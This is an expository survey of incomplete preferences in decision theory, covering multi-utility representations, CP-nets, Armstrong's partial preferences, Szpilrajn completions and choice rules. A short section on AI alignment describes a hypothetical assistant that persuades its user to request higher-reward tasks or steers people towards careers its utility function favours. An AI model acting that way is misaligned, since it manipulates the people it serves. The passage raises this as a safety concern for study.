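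Dubra and colleagues' proof is geometrical. Independence implies that only the difference between two lotteries matters, so an agent who weakly prefers p to q must also weakly prefer r to s whenever r − s is a positive multiple of p − q. We can therefore collect all the differences p − q for which p ≽ q, along with their positive multiples, into one set of preferred directions. This set is a convex cone, because adding two preferred directions, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary.

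Now take two lotteries p′ and q′ where she does not weakly prefer p′ to q′. The direction p′ − q′ then lies outside the cone. By a standard theorem, some flat surface through the origin has the whole cone on one side and p′ − q′ strictly on the other. This surface corresponds to a utility function that gives every direction in the cone a value of zero or more, so it is consistent with all her weak preferences, but it gives p′ a lower expected utility than q′. She therefore weakly prefers p to q exactly when every utility function consistent with her weak preferences gives p at least as high an expected utility as q.

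The job example can be drawn in a plane, with changes in pay on one axis and changes in free time on the other. The cone is a wedge containing every change that has a value of at least zero at weights of both 0.4 and 0.6. Going from B to A is a change of (6, −6), which is outside the wedge because it is worth −1.2 at a weight of 0.4. Going from A to B is a change of (−6, 6), which is also outside because it is worth −1.2 at a weight of 0.6. If her preferences were complete, the wedge would widen to half of the plane, and only one weight would fit her preferences.

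Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. The two weights 0.4 and 0.6 represent the same preferences as the whole range between them, because every function in the range is a weighted average of the functions at its ends. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same larger set. To generate it, we multiply the functions by non-negative numbers, add them together, add constants and include the limits. For one function, this reduces to the familiar rule that we may change the zero point and the size of the unit. Adding a weight of 0.5 to the job-seeker's set therefore leaves the preferences unchanged, while adding 0.7 creates new gaps.

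The theorem also supports Aumann's approach, since Dubra and colleagues use it to prove that a continuous one-way utility function always exists under their axioms. They build this function by adding up functions from the representing set, each with a small enough multiplier to keep the sum finite. A function from the edge of the set might not be a one-way utility. For example, the job-seeker strictly prefers an offer of (5, 6) to B, but at a weight of 0.4 both have utility 5.6. A weight of 0.5, which combines the two ends, gives the offer the higher utility. Maximizing a one-way utility finds one option that she ranks below no other, whereas the full set of functions identifies every such option.

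Mathematicians have since looked for the weakest conditions for such a result. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* considers spaces more general than lotteries and replaces continuity with a weaker condition that concerns only mixtures. This condition guarantees that a set of functions can represent the preferences when the space has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many. These complications do not arise for a finite list of prizes, such as the job offers.

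### Gaps from beliefs and gaps from tastes

The job-seeker knows what A and B offer, so the gap between them comes from her values. Her preferences could also have a gap because she doesn't know how probable the outcomes are. Suppose a young firm offers her a job that has utility 8 if the firm survives and 2 if it fails, while a secure job has utility 5. Her evidence supports any probability of survival from 0.4 to 0.6. At probability π, the job at the young firm has expected utility 8π + 2(1 − π), or 2 + 6π, which ranges from 4.4 to 5.6. She has no ranking of the two jobs because this range includes values both below and above 5.

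The formula is the same as the one for offer A, with the probability of survival in place of the weight on pay. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a model of this kind in the 1980s, with many probability distributions and one utility function. It is called Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls this "indecisiveness in beliefs". It contrasts this with "indecisiveness in tastes", which it models with one probability distribution and many utility functions, and it gives axioms for the tastes model.

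More information about the world could close one of the two kinds of gap but not the other. A reliable report on the young firm's finances could settle whether she ranks that job above the secure one. No report would help her compare A and B, because she already knows their pay and hours. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) gives a similar case from medicine, in which a patient may be unable to say whether she prefers a treatment that adds 20 years of life at 70 per cent quality or one that adds 15 years at 90 per cent.

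Karni and Vierø also propose ways to measure each kind of gap. To measure gaps in belief about an event, we offer someone a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with the same two prizes and a stated chance of winning, then find the range of chances over which she prefers neither. For the young firm's survival, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so the measure is its width, 0.2. To measure gaps in taste, we use a lottery with stated odds and find the range of sure payments over which she prefers neither. If she has no preference between a fair coin toss for $100 and any sure sum from $35 to $45, the measure is $10.

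If her preferences have a representation in which any probability distribution in one set can be paired with any utility function in another, the measure of belief equals the highest probability of the event minus the lowest. This is attractive because the measure then doesn't depend on her tastes or the size of the prizes. Karni and Vierø's measure for both kinds of gap together does depend on the prizes, because larger stakes make a bet riskier.

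They take strict preference as basic and distinguish indifference from a gap by looking at her other preferences. They count f as at least as good as g if every option she prefers to f is one she also prefers to g. She is indifferent between f and g if each is at least as good as the other in this sense. She has a gap if she prefers neither and is not indifferent. On this definition, A and B are not equals, because she prefers A-plus to A but not to B.

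### When beliefs and tastes are both unsettled

A person may be unsure of the probabilities and also have unsettled tastes. One way to model this is to pair every member of a set of probability distributions with every member of a separate set of utility functions. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) observed that this pairing arises naturally when people assess probabilities and utilities separately, but he thought the method lacked a compelling basis in axioms. Karni and Vierø credit Galaabaatar and Karni with supplying axioms for it in 2013.

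Another way is to keep a list of pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function. A list of pairs can record a link between beliefs and tastes. For example, a couple might be deciding together whether one of them should join the young firm. One is optimistic about the firm and cares mostly about pay, while the other is pessimistic and cares mostly about free time. Separate sets of probability distributions and utility functions would also include an optimist who cares mostly about free time, and the couple's joint ranking would then need that imaginary person's agreement.

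Pairs cause a mathematical problem because the average of two pairs need not be a pair. Nau illustrates this using an example from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane with two possible states of the world and three prizes. The best prize has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0.

| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of the middle prize in state 1 | Utility of the middle prize in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
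| First pair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second pair | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average of the two | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.231 |

The value of a prize in a state is the state's probability times the prize's utility. In state 1, the middle prize is worth 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on the first pair and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 on the second, so its average value is 0.065. Dividing by the state's average probability of 0.2 gives a utility of 0.325. The same calculation for state 2 gives 0.185 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.231. After averaging, the same prize therefore has a higher utility in state 1 than in state 2.

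If two pairs, each made up of one belief and one set of tastes, both favour one option over another, so does their average. Preferences based on unanimity therefore cannot exclude the average, even though it is not itself such a pair. Separating beliefs from tastes therefore takes more than dropping completeness from the usual axioms.

The usual axioms include state-independence. It requires that if someone prefers one lottery to another given an event to which she assigns at least some definite positive probability, she has the same preference given any other event. When preferences are complete, only one evaluation fits them, and this axiom forces it to be a pair. Nau proves that without completeness, the axiom guarantees that the set contains at least one pair, but the set may also contain evaluations that are not averages of pairs. The axiom constrains the set less when a person has many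 gaps, because it works by extending preferences from one event to others and she has few preferences to extend.

In Nau's three-state example, the usual axioms imply only that one option has an expected utility of at least 0.5, but every probability-utility pair that agrees with the person's stated preferences gives it at least 0.564. Nau removes this difference with a stronger form of state-independence. It also covers preferences that appear only when a lottery tied to one event is part of a larger mixture, and it adjusts the mixture for how probable the events might be. Applying it once raises the lower limit to 0.54, and repeated applications bring the limit toward 0.564. With this axiom, every member of the representing set is a probability-utility pair or an average of such pairs.

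Seidenfeld suggested filling in the missing preferences by indirect reasoning instead. If preferring a sure thing to the option would contradict the axioms, the person should prefer the option. This requires no new condition on states, but it means treating the fact that a preference is ruled out as a reason for holding the opposite one. Someone who thinks gaps can be reasonable may object to that step.

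Even with a stronger axiom, part of the division between beliefs and tastes is a convention. Nau points out that a person who values all prizes more highly in one state will choose exactly as if she thought that state more probable, so no one can tell from her preferences whether she values the prizes more in that state or thinks it more probable.

A set of utility functions can also be interpreted in more than one way. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) distinguish people who cannot rank some alternatives from people with complete preferences that an observer has only partly identified. After a short interview, a careers adviser might know only that a job-seeker's weight on pay is between 0.4 and 0.6, when it is actually 0.55. The adviser would write down the same set of functions for a job-seeker whose values don't determine the weight any more precisely than that range.

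### Adding a second relation

A person with a gap in her preferences often has to choose anyway, and a set of utility functions does not show what she would choose. One response, in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009), is to describe her with two relations. The first, called objective rationality, is incomplete and covers preferences that she could convince any reasonable person to accept, given her own goals. The second, called subjective rationality, is complete and covers choices that nobody could convince her were wrong.

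Both relations use the same utility function and the same set of probability distributions. Choosing f over g is objectively rational if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in the set. It is subjectively rational if f's lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as g's. Every objectively rational choice is also subjectively rational, because if f does at least as well as g under every distribution, its lowest expected utility cannot be below g's.

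In the earlier example, the job at the young firm has an expected utility of 4.4 at worst, while the secure job has 5. Neither is objectively better, but the subjective relation favours the secure job. It favours a sure outcome whenever she cannot show that the uncertain option is at least as good, because the uncertain option then has a lower expected utility than the sure outcome under at least one distribution, and so its lowest expected utility is lower too.

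Suppose that a rival firm will prosper only if the young firm fails, so a job there has utility 2 if the young firm survives and 8 if it fails. Its expected utility also runs from 4.4 to 5.6. The subjective relation ranks the two jobs equally, since both have a minimum of 4.4, but the objective relation has a gap between them. Both relations rank two copies of the same contract equally. If we had only the complete relation, we would count both comparisons as indifference. But we still need it, because we can't learn from the incomplete relation alone that she prefers the secure job when she has to decide.

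Gilboa and colleagues compare the two relations with criminal and civil law. A criminal court convicts only if it can show guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and otherwise returns a default verdict. A civil court has no obvious default and has to decide between the parties, even if its reasons are weaker. The model assumes that the decision-maker has a well-defined utility function, so it applies to the young firm but would need changes to apply to A and B.

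In *Preference Structures*, Nishimura and Ok (2018) apply the idea more widely. Their incomplete relation ≽ contains the comparisons that a person finds easy and is sure about. Their complete relation R contains her observed choices between pairs of options, so x R y means that an observer has seen her choose x over y at least once. R need not be transitive, because she may choose inconsistently when the choices are hard.

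Two conditions connect the relations. First, if she is sure that she prefers one option to another, or that the two are equal, her choices must reveal the same ranking. Second, if x R y and y ≽ z, then x R z, and likewise if x ≽ y and y R z, then x R z. For instance, the job-seeker is sure that A-plus is better than A, so if she sometimes chooses A over B, she must sometimes choose A-plus over B. She may sometimes choose B over either, so B can be level with both offers under R even though A-plus ranks above A.

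Nishimura and Ok prove that for any such pair of relations there is a set of transitive rankings, possibly with gaps, that generates both. The agent is sure of a comparison when every ranking in the set includes it, and she may choose according to it when at least one ranking does. This representation uses the disagreements between rankings, which the unanimity rule ignores.

The model also allows cycles among hard choices. Suppose she is unsure about every comparison between a job, a degree and a year abroad. She might still always choose the job over the degree, the degree over the year abroad, and the year abroad over the job. No set of ordinary utility functions could generate this pattern. For her never to choose the degree over the job, every function would have to give the job a strictly higher value, and likewise for the other two pairs. Each function would then have to value the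 job above itself, which is impossible. The drawback of this flexibility is that ≽ cannot be observed, because her choices do not show how sure she was. Many pairs of relations may fit the same choices. Nishimura and Ok can identify the pair with the fewest gaps, but her actual preferences may have more gaps than that.

### Degrees of confidence

People can be more or less sure of a preference. Hill (2012), in *Confidence in preferences*, describes someone who is confident that she would sacrifice one life to save a thousand. She also thinks she would sacrifice one to save ten, but is less confident, and she is less confident still about sacrificing an ordinary person to save ten petty criminals. A single set of rankings cannot represent these differences, because it treats each comparison as either settled or entirely open.

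Hill replaces the single set with a series of sets, each contained in the next. The members are complete rankings of the options, and the model deals with choices whose results are certain. A preference on which every ranking in a small set agrees counts as tentative. If every ranking in a larger set agrees on it too, she is more confident in it. The job-seeker might have three sets, based on these weights on pay:

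| Weights in the set | What the rankings agree on |
|---|---|
| 0.55 only | A-plus over A, A over B, and A-plus over B |
| 0.48 to 0.58 | A-plus over A, and A-plus over B |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | A-plus over A |

She is most confident that A-plus is better than A, less confident that it is better than B, and least confident that A is better than B. The widest set alone would not distinguish her view of A and B from her view of A-plus and B, and the weight of 0.55 alone would make all three preferences look equally firm. In Hill's model, the smallest set can contain more than one ranking, so she need not have a best guess about every pair.

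The model preserves transitivity at each level of confidence, because every ranking in the sets is transitive. If an agent is confident to some degree that x is better than y, and to the same degree that y is better than z, she must be at least that confident that x is better than z. Hill thinks this is reasonable. Confidence in this sense differs from probability, since someone who thinks each of two comparisons 90 per cent likely to be right may think it less likely that both are.

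Hill connects confidence to choice through the importance of the decision. A more important decision calls for a larger set of utility functions, so fewer of the decision maker's preferences are firm enough to use, and she may have to defer the decision. How quickly the set grows depends on how cautious she is. Two people who hold the same preferences with the same confidence can therefore differ in whether they are ready to sign a contract.

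A set of rankings can also record links between comparisons, which an incomplete ranking can't. With three options, x, y and z, one set might contain only the ranking x-y-z and its reverse, while another contains all six possible orders. Both sets leave every pair unranked. But in the smaller set, every ranking that puts x above y also puts y above z, which isn't true of the larger set. Someone whose views match the smaller set would know that settling one comparison would settle the others. Hill gives up this information to keep his theory close to what choices can reveal. He adds to each set every ranking that respects its unanimous preferences, which turns the smaller set into the larger one.

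## Partial preferences and how they are combined

People rarely describe their values by ranking whole outcomes. The job-seeker is more likely to say that more free time is better, other things being equal. This is a partial preference, because it concerns one feature of a job and holds the others fixed. A person can have hundreds of partial preferences that still leave many pairs of outcomes unranked. Anyone who combines them into a single ranking has to decide how to handle those pairs.

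### Preferences with other things equal

In 1996, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described telling his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant only that it was better than a square table of much the same height, wood and price. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, quote his example and give this kind of preference a formal reading. If (p, t) is a job with pay p and free time t, then "more free time is better, other things equal" means that (p, t) ≻ (p, s) for every p whenever t is greater than s, so the statement compares two jobs only if their pay is the same.

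A partial preference is ambiguous unless it is clear what stays fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat. She may mean that she would rather have a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog. If she already has a cat, she may mean that she would like a dog as well, and if she already has a dog, she may mean that she doesn't want to add a cat.

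The table shows which jobs the job-seeker's statement ranks, and what changes if she adds that more pay is better, other things equal.

| Pair | Free time statement only | Both statements |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 3) and A (8, 2) | (8, 3) is better | (8, 3) is better |
| A-plus (9, 2) and A (8, 2) | No ranking | A-plus is better |
| (9, 3) and A (8, 2) | No ranking | (9, 3) is better |
| A (8, 2) and B (2, 8) | No ranking | No ranking |
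| (10, 7) and B (2, 8) | No ranking | No ranking |

The third row requires two steps. (9, 3) is better than (9, 2) because it has more free time, and (9, 2) is better than (8, 2) because it has more pay, so transitivity ranks (9, 3) above (8, 2). No such chain connects A and B, since one is better on pay and the other on free time.

Most people would give up one point of free time for eight points of pay, but these two statements do not rank the options in the last row, because neither contains an exchange rate. Together, they give the same ranking as unanimity among all weights on pay strictly between 0 and 1. The narrower range of weights used earlier, from 0.4 to 0.6, does rank (10, 7) above B.

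### Conditional preference networks

A preference about one feature often depends on another feature. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, whatever the wine, but she prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records such preferences in a diagram. Each feature has a table of preferences, and arrows run to it from the features those preferences depend on, so in this example an arrow runs from soup to wine.

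These preferences are enough to rank all four dinners:

1. Fish soup with white wine is better than fish soup with red, because she prefers white with fish.
2. Fish soup with red wine is better than vegetable soup with red, because only the soup differs.
3. Vegetable soup with red wine is better than vegetable soup with white, because she prefers red with vegetables.

The diner never said whether she prefers fish soup with the wrong wine to vegetable soup with the right wine, but step 2 ranks the fish soup higher because she claimed to prefer it whatever the wine. If she would rather have vegetable soup when only red wine is available, that claim was too strong.

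Suppose the menu also includes a main course. She prefers meat to fish, and she wants fish soup if the main course is meat but vegetable soup if it is fish. With her two preferences about wine, this makes five statements about eight dinners, and they rank 27 of the 28 pairs. They don't rank meat with white wine against fish with red wine when both come with vegetable soup. The first dinner has the better main course but the worse wine, much as offer A has better pay but less free time.

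CP-nets can describe preferences over many outcomes with few statements. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 outcomes, which form more than half a million pairs. If the preference about each feature depends on at most one other feature, 20 statements are enough to specify the network.

Finding the best outcome in a network without loops is easy. We start with the features that depend on nothing, choose the best value for each, and then follow the arrows, choosing the best value for each later feature given the choices already made. Comparing two outcomes is much harder. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), it is NP-hard even without loops, which means no known method stays fast in every case as the number of features grows. A person may therefore be unable to work out whether her own statements rank two outcomes or leave them unranked.

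CP-nets also show that indifference is a stronger claim than it appears. Suppose the job-seeker says that, other things equal, she is indifferent between an office in the city and one in the country. In the city she would rather have a rail pass than a parking space, and in the country she would rather have the parking space. These statements give the following chain:

city with pass ≻ city with parking ~ country with parking ≻ country with pass ~ city with pass

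The city job with a rail pass therefore ranks above itself. Boutilier and colleagues conclude from a case of this form that someone with such conditional preferences cannot be indifferent about the first feature when everything else is held fixed. She probably wants the office and transport to match, and could express this by treating each combination of the two as a value of a single feature. Her other two statements would have been consistent if she had said nothing about the office's location.

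### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, used partial preferences to model human values. He wanted to combine a person's partial preferences into one utility function that an AI system could use. He defines a partial preference as a comparison inside a person's mental model. In his example from *Partial preferences and models*, someone deciding whether to walk or run home might think about how tired they are, or whether they will be late to meet a friend, but not about Sweden's GDP or how far the Voyager 2 probe is from Earth.

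His first definition divides the description of a world into foreground variables, y, and background variables, z. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and the judgement that (y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z) for every z. The background has to stay within a normal range. Voyager 2, for example, is normally part of the background, but it would matter if it were about to land on him. One reader noticed the similarity to philosophers' work on "ceteris paribus" laws, which hold only when other things are equal.

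This definition compares only two foreground values, so it cannot express the view that a world is better when more people are smiling. In July 2019, Armstrong replaced it with a preorder over worlds. A preorder is a transitive relation that ranks every world at least as high as itself, so it is weak preference without the assumption of completeness. The preorder for smiles ranks one world at least as high as another if at least as many people are smiling in the first and the two worlds are otherwise the same.

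### Chains and cycles

Armstrong then derived a utility function from the preorder. In the simplest case, the worlds form separate chains, each fully ranked, with no comparisons between chains. He spaced the utilities in each chain two points apart and centred them on zero. A chain of three worlds gets −2, 0 and 2, and a chain of four gets −3, −1, 1 and 3. A world that the partial preference does not cover gets 0.

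Suppose jobs can have pay of 2, 5, 8 or 9 and free time of 2, 5 or 8. "More free time is better" gives one chain for each level of pay, and "more pay is better" gives one chain for each level of free time. If the two partial preferences have equal weight, we can add their utilities.

| Offer | Utility from free time | Utility from pay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 2) | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| B (2, 8) | 2 | −3 | −1 |
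| A-plus (9, 2) | −2 | 3 | 1 |

Neither partial preference compares A with B, but adding the two gives A and B the same total. The sum also ranks A-plus above B, although the job-seeker does not prefer A-plus to B. The tie depends on which jobs we listed. If we add jobs with pay of 3 and 4, A's total rises to 1 and B's falls to −3.

One of Armstrong's readers raised this problem with two chains, one of four worlds, whose top world scores 3, and one of three, whose top world scores 2. The reader then added two copies of the shorter chain's lowest world, each differing by the position of a single atom and ranked very slightly lower. The top world of that chain now scores 4, which reverses the order of the two top worlds. Armstrong replied that all comparisons within one partial preference should have the same weight, and that such tiny preferences belong in a separate one with a very low weight.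 This solves the problem for the atoms but not for the extra pay levels, because those are ordinary differences in pay.

Another question was why a preorder should form separate chains, since someone might rank w₃ above both w₁ and w₂ without comparing w₁ and w₂. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, and had a more general method for such cases. It makes the steps between neighbouring worlds as even as it can, by minimizing the sum of their squares while keeping their total fixed. In this example, it puts w₃ two points above both w₁ and w₂, so those two get the same utility even though the person never compared them.

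A reader also objected to Armstrong's description of separate chains as the "sensible" case. Suppose someone prefers more social connection once everyone has food, water and shelter, and would prefer to be in a country with a good safety net if she were living in extreme poverty. These preferences form two chains, both centred on zero, so on average the utility function rates worlds where basic needs are met no higher than worlds of extreme poverty. Armstrong's answer was to add a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having all needs met. This works if the person supplies that preference, but until she does, the function contains a comparison she would reject.

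Preorders can also contain loops of weak preferences. Armstrong imagines someone who thinks that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise around the coast. When a reader asked what the method does with w₁ < w₂ < w₃ < w₁, Armstrong answered that no preorder can contain a loop of strict preferences. It can contain w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ w₃ ≤ w₁, and transitivity then makes all three worlds equal, so the method treats them as one. This is consistent, but the method then records a traveller who strictly prefers each city to the one before it as indifferent between them all.

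### Why missing comparisons are not zeros

Armstrong himself found a simpler case in which adding utilities fails. A person makes five equally weighted comparisons among five outcomes, P, Q, R, S and T. In each comparison, the better outcome gains half a point, the worse one loses half a point, and the other three get zero.

| Comparison | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P over Q | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
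| P over R | ½ | 0 | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| Q over R | 0 | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| Q over S | 0 | ½ | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| Q over T | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | −1 | −½ | −½ |

P and Q get the same total, although the person ranks P higher in the only direct comparison between them. If the person also preferred Q to a sixth outcome, Q's total would rise to 1½, above P's.

The zeros cause the error. In the fourth row, the person compared only Q and S, but giving P a zero places it half a point below Q and half a point above S, which contradicts her first comparison. Q gains from beating S and T, while P gains nothing because it was not in those comparisons. Filling a gap with a neutral number therefore adds information that the person never gave.

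The method also counts some information twice. The preference for P over R already follows from preferring P to Q and Q to R. Those two comparisons alone put P one point above R, but adding the third increases the difference to two.

When we ask a person for a missing comparison, her answer may only combine partial preferences she already has. For example, she might rank P above S only because she prefers P to Q and Q to S. Armstrong considers whether ten firefighters should try to save a relic from the fire at Notre-Dame, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them would die. Someone might answer at once that no object is worth a life. Armstrong instead weighs the relic's history, the people who would miss it, the risks firefighters accept and the years they could lose. He counts his answer as a collection of partial preferences connected by reasoning.

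He fixes this by treating each comparison as a target for the difference between two utilities. A preference for P over Q with weight 1 sets a target of P's utility being one point higher than Q's. The method finds the utilities that come closest to meeting all the targets, measured by squared error. Pairs the person never compared have no target. If Q's utility is 0, the result is ⅔ for P, −⅔ for R and −1 for both S and T. P is now above Q, and the redundant comparison no longer inflates the difference between P and R.

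This corrects the mistake about P and Q but still fills the other gaps in the person's preferences. R now ranks above S, and S ties with T, though she compared neither pair. If her only comparisons were P over R and Q over S, no comparison would link the two pairs. Armstrong would then give both pairs the same average utility, so P and Q would tie only because of that convention.

Armstrong knows that human preferences are not utility functions, but he wants to have a utility function because he expects it to remain stable if an agent modifies itself and to be easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another. He is less sure that partial preferences need to cover every outcome before they are combined.

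The same problem arises without numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule on which two options tie whenever each is better than the other in some respect. On this rule A ties with B, and B ties with A-plus, but A-plus is better than A, so the resulting preferences are not transitive. The rule also makes (10, 7) equal to B, so one point of free time offsets eight points of pay.

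More sophisticated rules also have problems. Steedman and Krause proved in 1986 that no rule using only the rankings in each respect can meet four plausible conditions and also guarantee a complete and transitive overall ranking. Allowing the overall ranking to be incomplete may avoid this problem.

### Completions

A completion fills every gap in a person's preferences while keeping all the strict preferences and indifferences they already have. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every strict partial order has a completion. Every preorder also has one, and *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of this.

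The proof ranks one unranked pair at a time. If x and y are unranked, we place x below y. Transitivity then requires everything ranked no higher than x to go below everything ranked at least as high as y. This cannot contradict an existing preference, because it would do so only if y already ranked no higher than x, and x and y were unranked. With finitely many options, we repeat this until every pair is ranked. With infinitely many, the proof relies on a principle of set theory that guarantees a completion without showing how to build one. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) therefore calls the theorem non-constructive.

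We could equally well have placed y below x, so every gap can be filled in at least two ways. The job-seeker's only preference among the three offers is for A-plus over A. This partial preference has five completions, and each matches some weight on pay between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Completion | Weight on pay |
|---|---|
| B ≻ A-plus ≻ A | Below 6/13 (about 0.46) |
| B ~ A-plus ≻ A | Exactly 6/13 |
| A-plus ≻ B ≻ A | Between 6/13 and 0.5 |
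| A-plus ≻ A ~ B | Exactly 0.5 |
| A-plus ≻ A ≻ B | Above 0.5 |

The theorem gives no reason to regard any of these as her real ranking. The number of completions also grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options with no rankings among them have 3,628,800 completions, even excluding ties.

Dushnik and Miller proved a related theorem, stated in *On extension of partial orders to total preorders with prescribed symmetric part* (2011), that every partial order is the intersection of all its complete extensions. These completions all agree on a comparison only if the original order already contained it. We can therefore recover a person's preferences from the whole set of completions, much as we can from a multi-utility representation, but not from a single completion.

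The same caution applies to rankings inferred from choices. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) notes that economists use variants of Szpilrajn's theorem to prove that some ranking can explain a person's choices if those choices meet a certain consistency condition. The proof does not show that the person had such a ranking in mind.

A list of partial preferences can be completed exactly when it contains no cycle with a strict preference in it. This result is by the economist Kotaro Suzumura, and Zeller and Stevens also verify it. For example, if someone strictly prefers each Australian city in a sequence to the one before it, and the first to the last, their preferences cannot be completed.

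Szpilrajn's theorem also does not guarantee that a completion will be continuous or obey the independence axiom for lotteries. A more careful construction can preserve some properties. For example, Mabrouk (2009) proves in *On the extension of a preorder under translation invariance* that if preferences don't change when the same amount is added to both options, some completion also has this property.

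### Keeping the gaps in AI systems

If a person's preferences have many completions, an AI system that adopts one of them may act on preferences she does not have. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise this concern about the usual practice of representing people's preferences with a utility or reward function. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. In their view, a utility function at best approximates preferences with such gaps.

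Their worry about completions is that a system might steer people towards particular careers because its utility function ranks those careers highest, although the people have not yet formed a preference. For instance, a careers assistant that used a weight of 0.55 on pay would consistently push the job-seeker towards A.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend studying representations that allow gaps in preferences, including CP-nets, vectors of rewards, and utilities expressed as intervals rather than single numbers. They do not suggest simply listing a person's comparisons, which would take up a lot of space and give little guidance in new situations. Part of the appeal of utility functions is that they are compact. They also propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where she can, and then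 decides using a ranking that may still have gaps.

They deny that rationality requires her to fill the gaps. They report that many decision theorists require only that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that some coherent completion exists. For options without risk, Szpilrajn's theorem shows that any transitive preferences meet this condition. The condition is much weaker than requiring a complete ranking, and it doesn't favour one completion over another.

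Gaps in preferences might also make AI systems safer. Suppose an assistant's utility is the total reward it receives for completing tasks. If translation earns more than scheduling, the assistant has a reason to persuade its user to ask for translations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving such a system preferences that are only locally complete. It would rank all the ways a day could go under the same schedule of tasks, but would not rank days with different schedules against each other. It would then try to do each task well without consistently favouring one schedule over another.

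These preferences have the same structure as Armstrong's separate chains. Converting them into a single utility function by his method would defeat their purpose. The top of a longer chain would score higher than the top of a shorter one, so the system would again have a reason to change the schedule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim that preferences must have gaps for a system to be safe, and they say it remains unclear how to build deliberate gaps into AI systems' preferences at scale.

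## Choosing when preferences have gaps

The job-seeker may have no ranking of offers A and B but still have to answer both employers by Friday. Decision theorists have looked for rules that determine which offers she may take without filling the gaps in her preferences.

### Optimal and maximal options

An option is optimal if the agent ranks it at least as high as every other available option, and maximal if she ranks no available option strictly above it. When her preferences are complete, every maximal option is also optimal, because if she ranks nothing above an option, she must rank it at least as high as everything else. When her preferences have gaps, an option can be maximal without being optimal. Suppose the job-seeker can have A, A-plus or B. A-plus and B are both maximal, but neither is optimal, because she ranks neither at least as high as the other. A is neither maximal nor optimal,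 because she ranks A-plus above it.

A finite menu always has at least one maximal option, meaning one that is no worse than any alternative, provided that the agent's strict preferences contain no cycle. It may not have an option that is at least as good as all the others. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014) report in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that the economist Amartya Sen drew on this distinction in ethics. He advised people who judge acts by their outcomes to aim for a maximal outcome.

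The simplest rule for the job-seeker is to choose any maximal option. Under a stricter rule, she may choose a maximal option only if at least one utility function in her set scores it highest. The two rules agree when the options are A, A-plus and B, since A-plus scores highest when pay has a weight of 0.6 and B scores highest when it has a weight of 0.4. They disagree if A-plus is replaced with job E, which scores 4.8 for both pay and free time.

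| Weight on pay | A (8, 2) | B (2, 8) | E (4.8, 4.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

E beats A at a weight of 0.4 and beats B at 0.6, so neither ranks above E. That makes E maximal, and the simple rule allows her to choose it. But at every weight either A or B scores at least 5, which is more than E does, so E never comes first and the stricter rule excludes it.

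There is some reason to favor the stricter rule here. A coin toss between A and B has an expected utility of 5 at every weight, so she prefers the toss to E. If she can toss a coin, the toss becomes an option on her menu and E is no longer maximal. More generally, when her weights form an unbroken range that includes its end points, any option that never comes first is worse than some lottery over the other options.

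However, the stricter rule can give different answers for the same preferences. Suppose E's scores rise to 5.3. E now comes first at a weight of 0.5, but still loses to B at 0.4 and to A at 0.6. The two end weights alone represent the same preferences as the whole range, yet the rule allows E if we use the whole range and forbids it if we use only the ends. We can avoid this by always using the largest set of weights that represents her preferences, but her preferences don't require this convention.

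Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes another refinement, called strong maximality. We first remove every option that ranks below another, then any option that the agent ranks as equal to one already removed. The second step matters only when weak preference is not transitive, because with transitive preferences whatever ranks above an option also ranks above its equals.

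### The money pump for preference gaps

Suppose the job-seeker holds offer A-plus. A recruiter offers to swap it for B, and since she doesn't prefer A-plus to B, she may accept. He then offers to swap B for A, and since she doesn't prefer B to A, she may accept again. If she accepts both swaps, she ends up with A, although she prefers A-plus and could have kept it. Each time, she chose a maximal option from the pair.

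The loss can also repeat. If she would pay ten cents to exchange A for A-plus, the recruiter can charge her ten cents for that exchange, then trade her B for A-plus and A for B, and do this as often as he likes. Bales and colleagues describe a cycle of this kind and conclude that a rule for single choices is not enough. They leave open what else an agent with gaps in her preferences would need.

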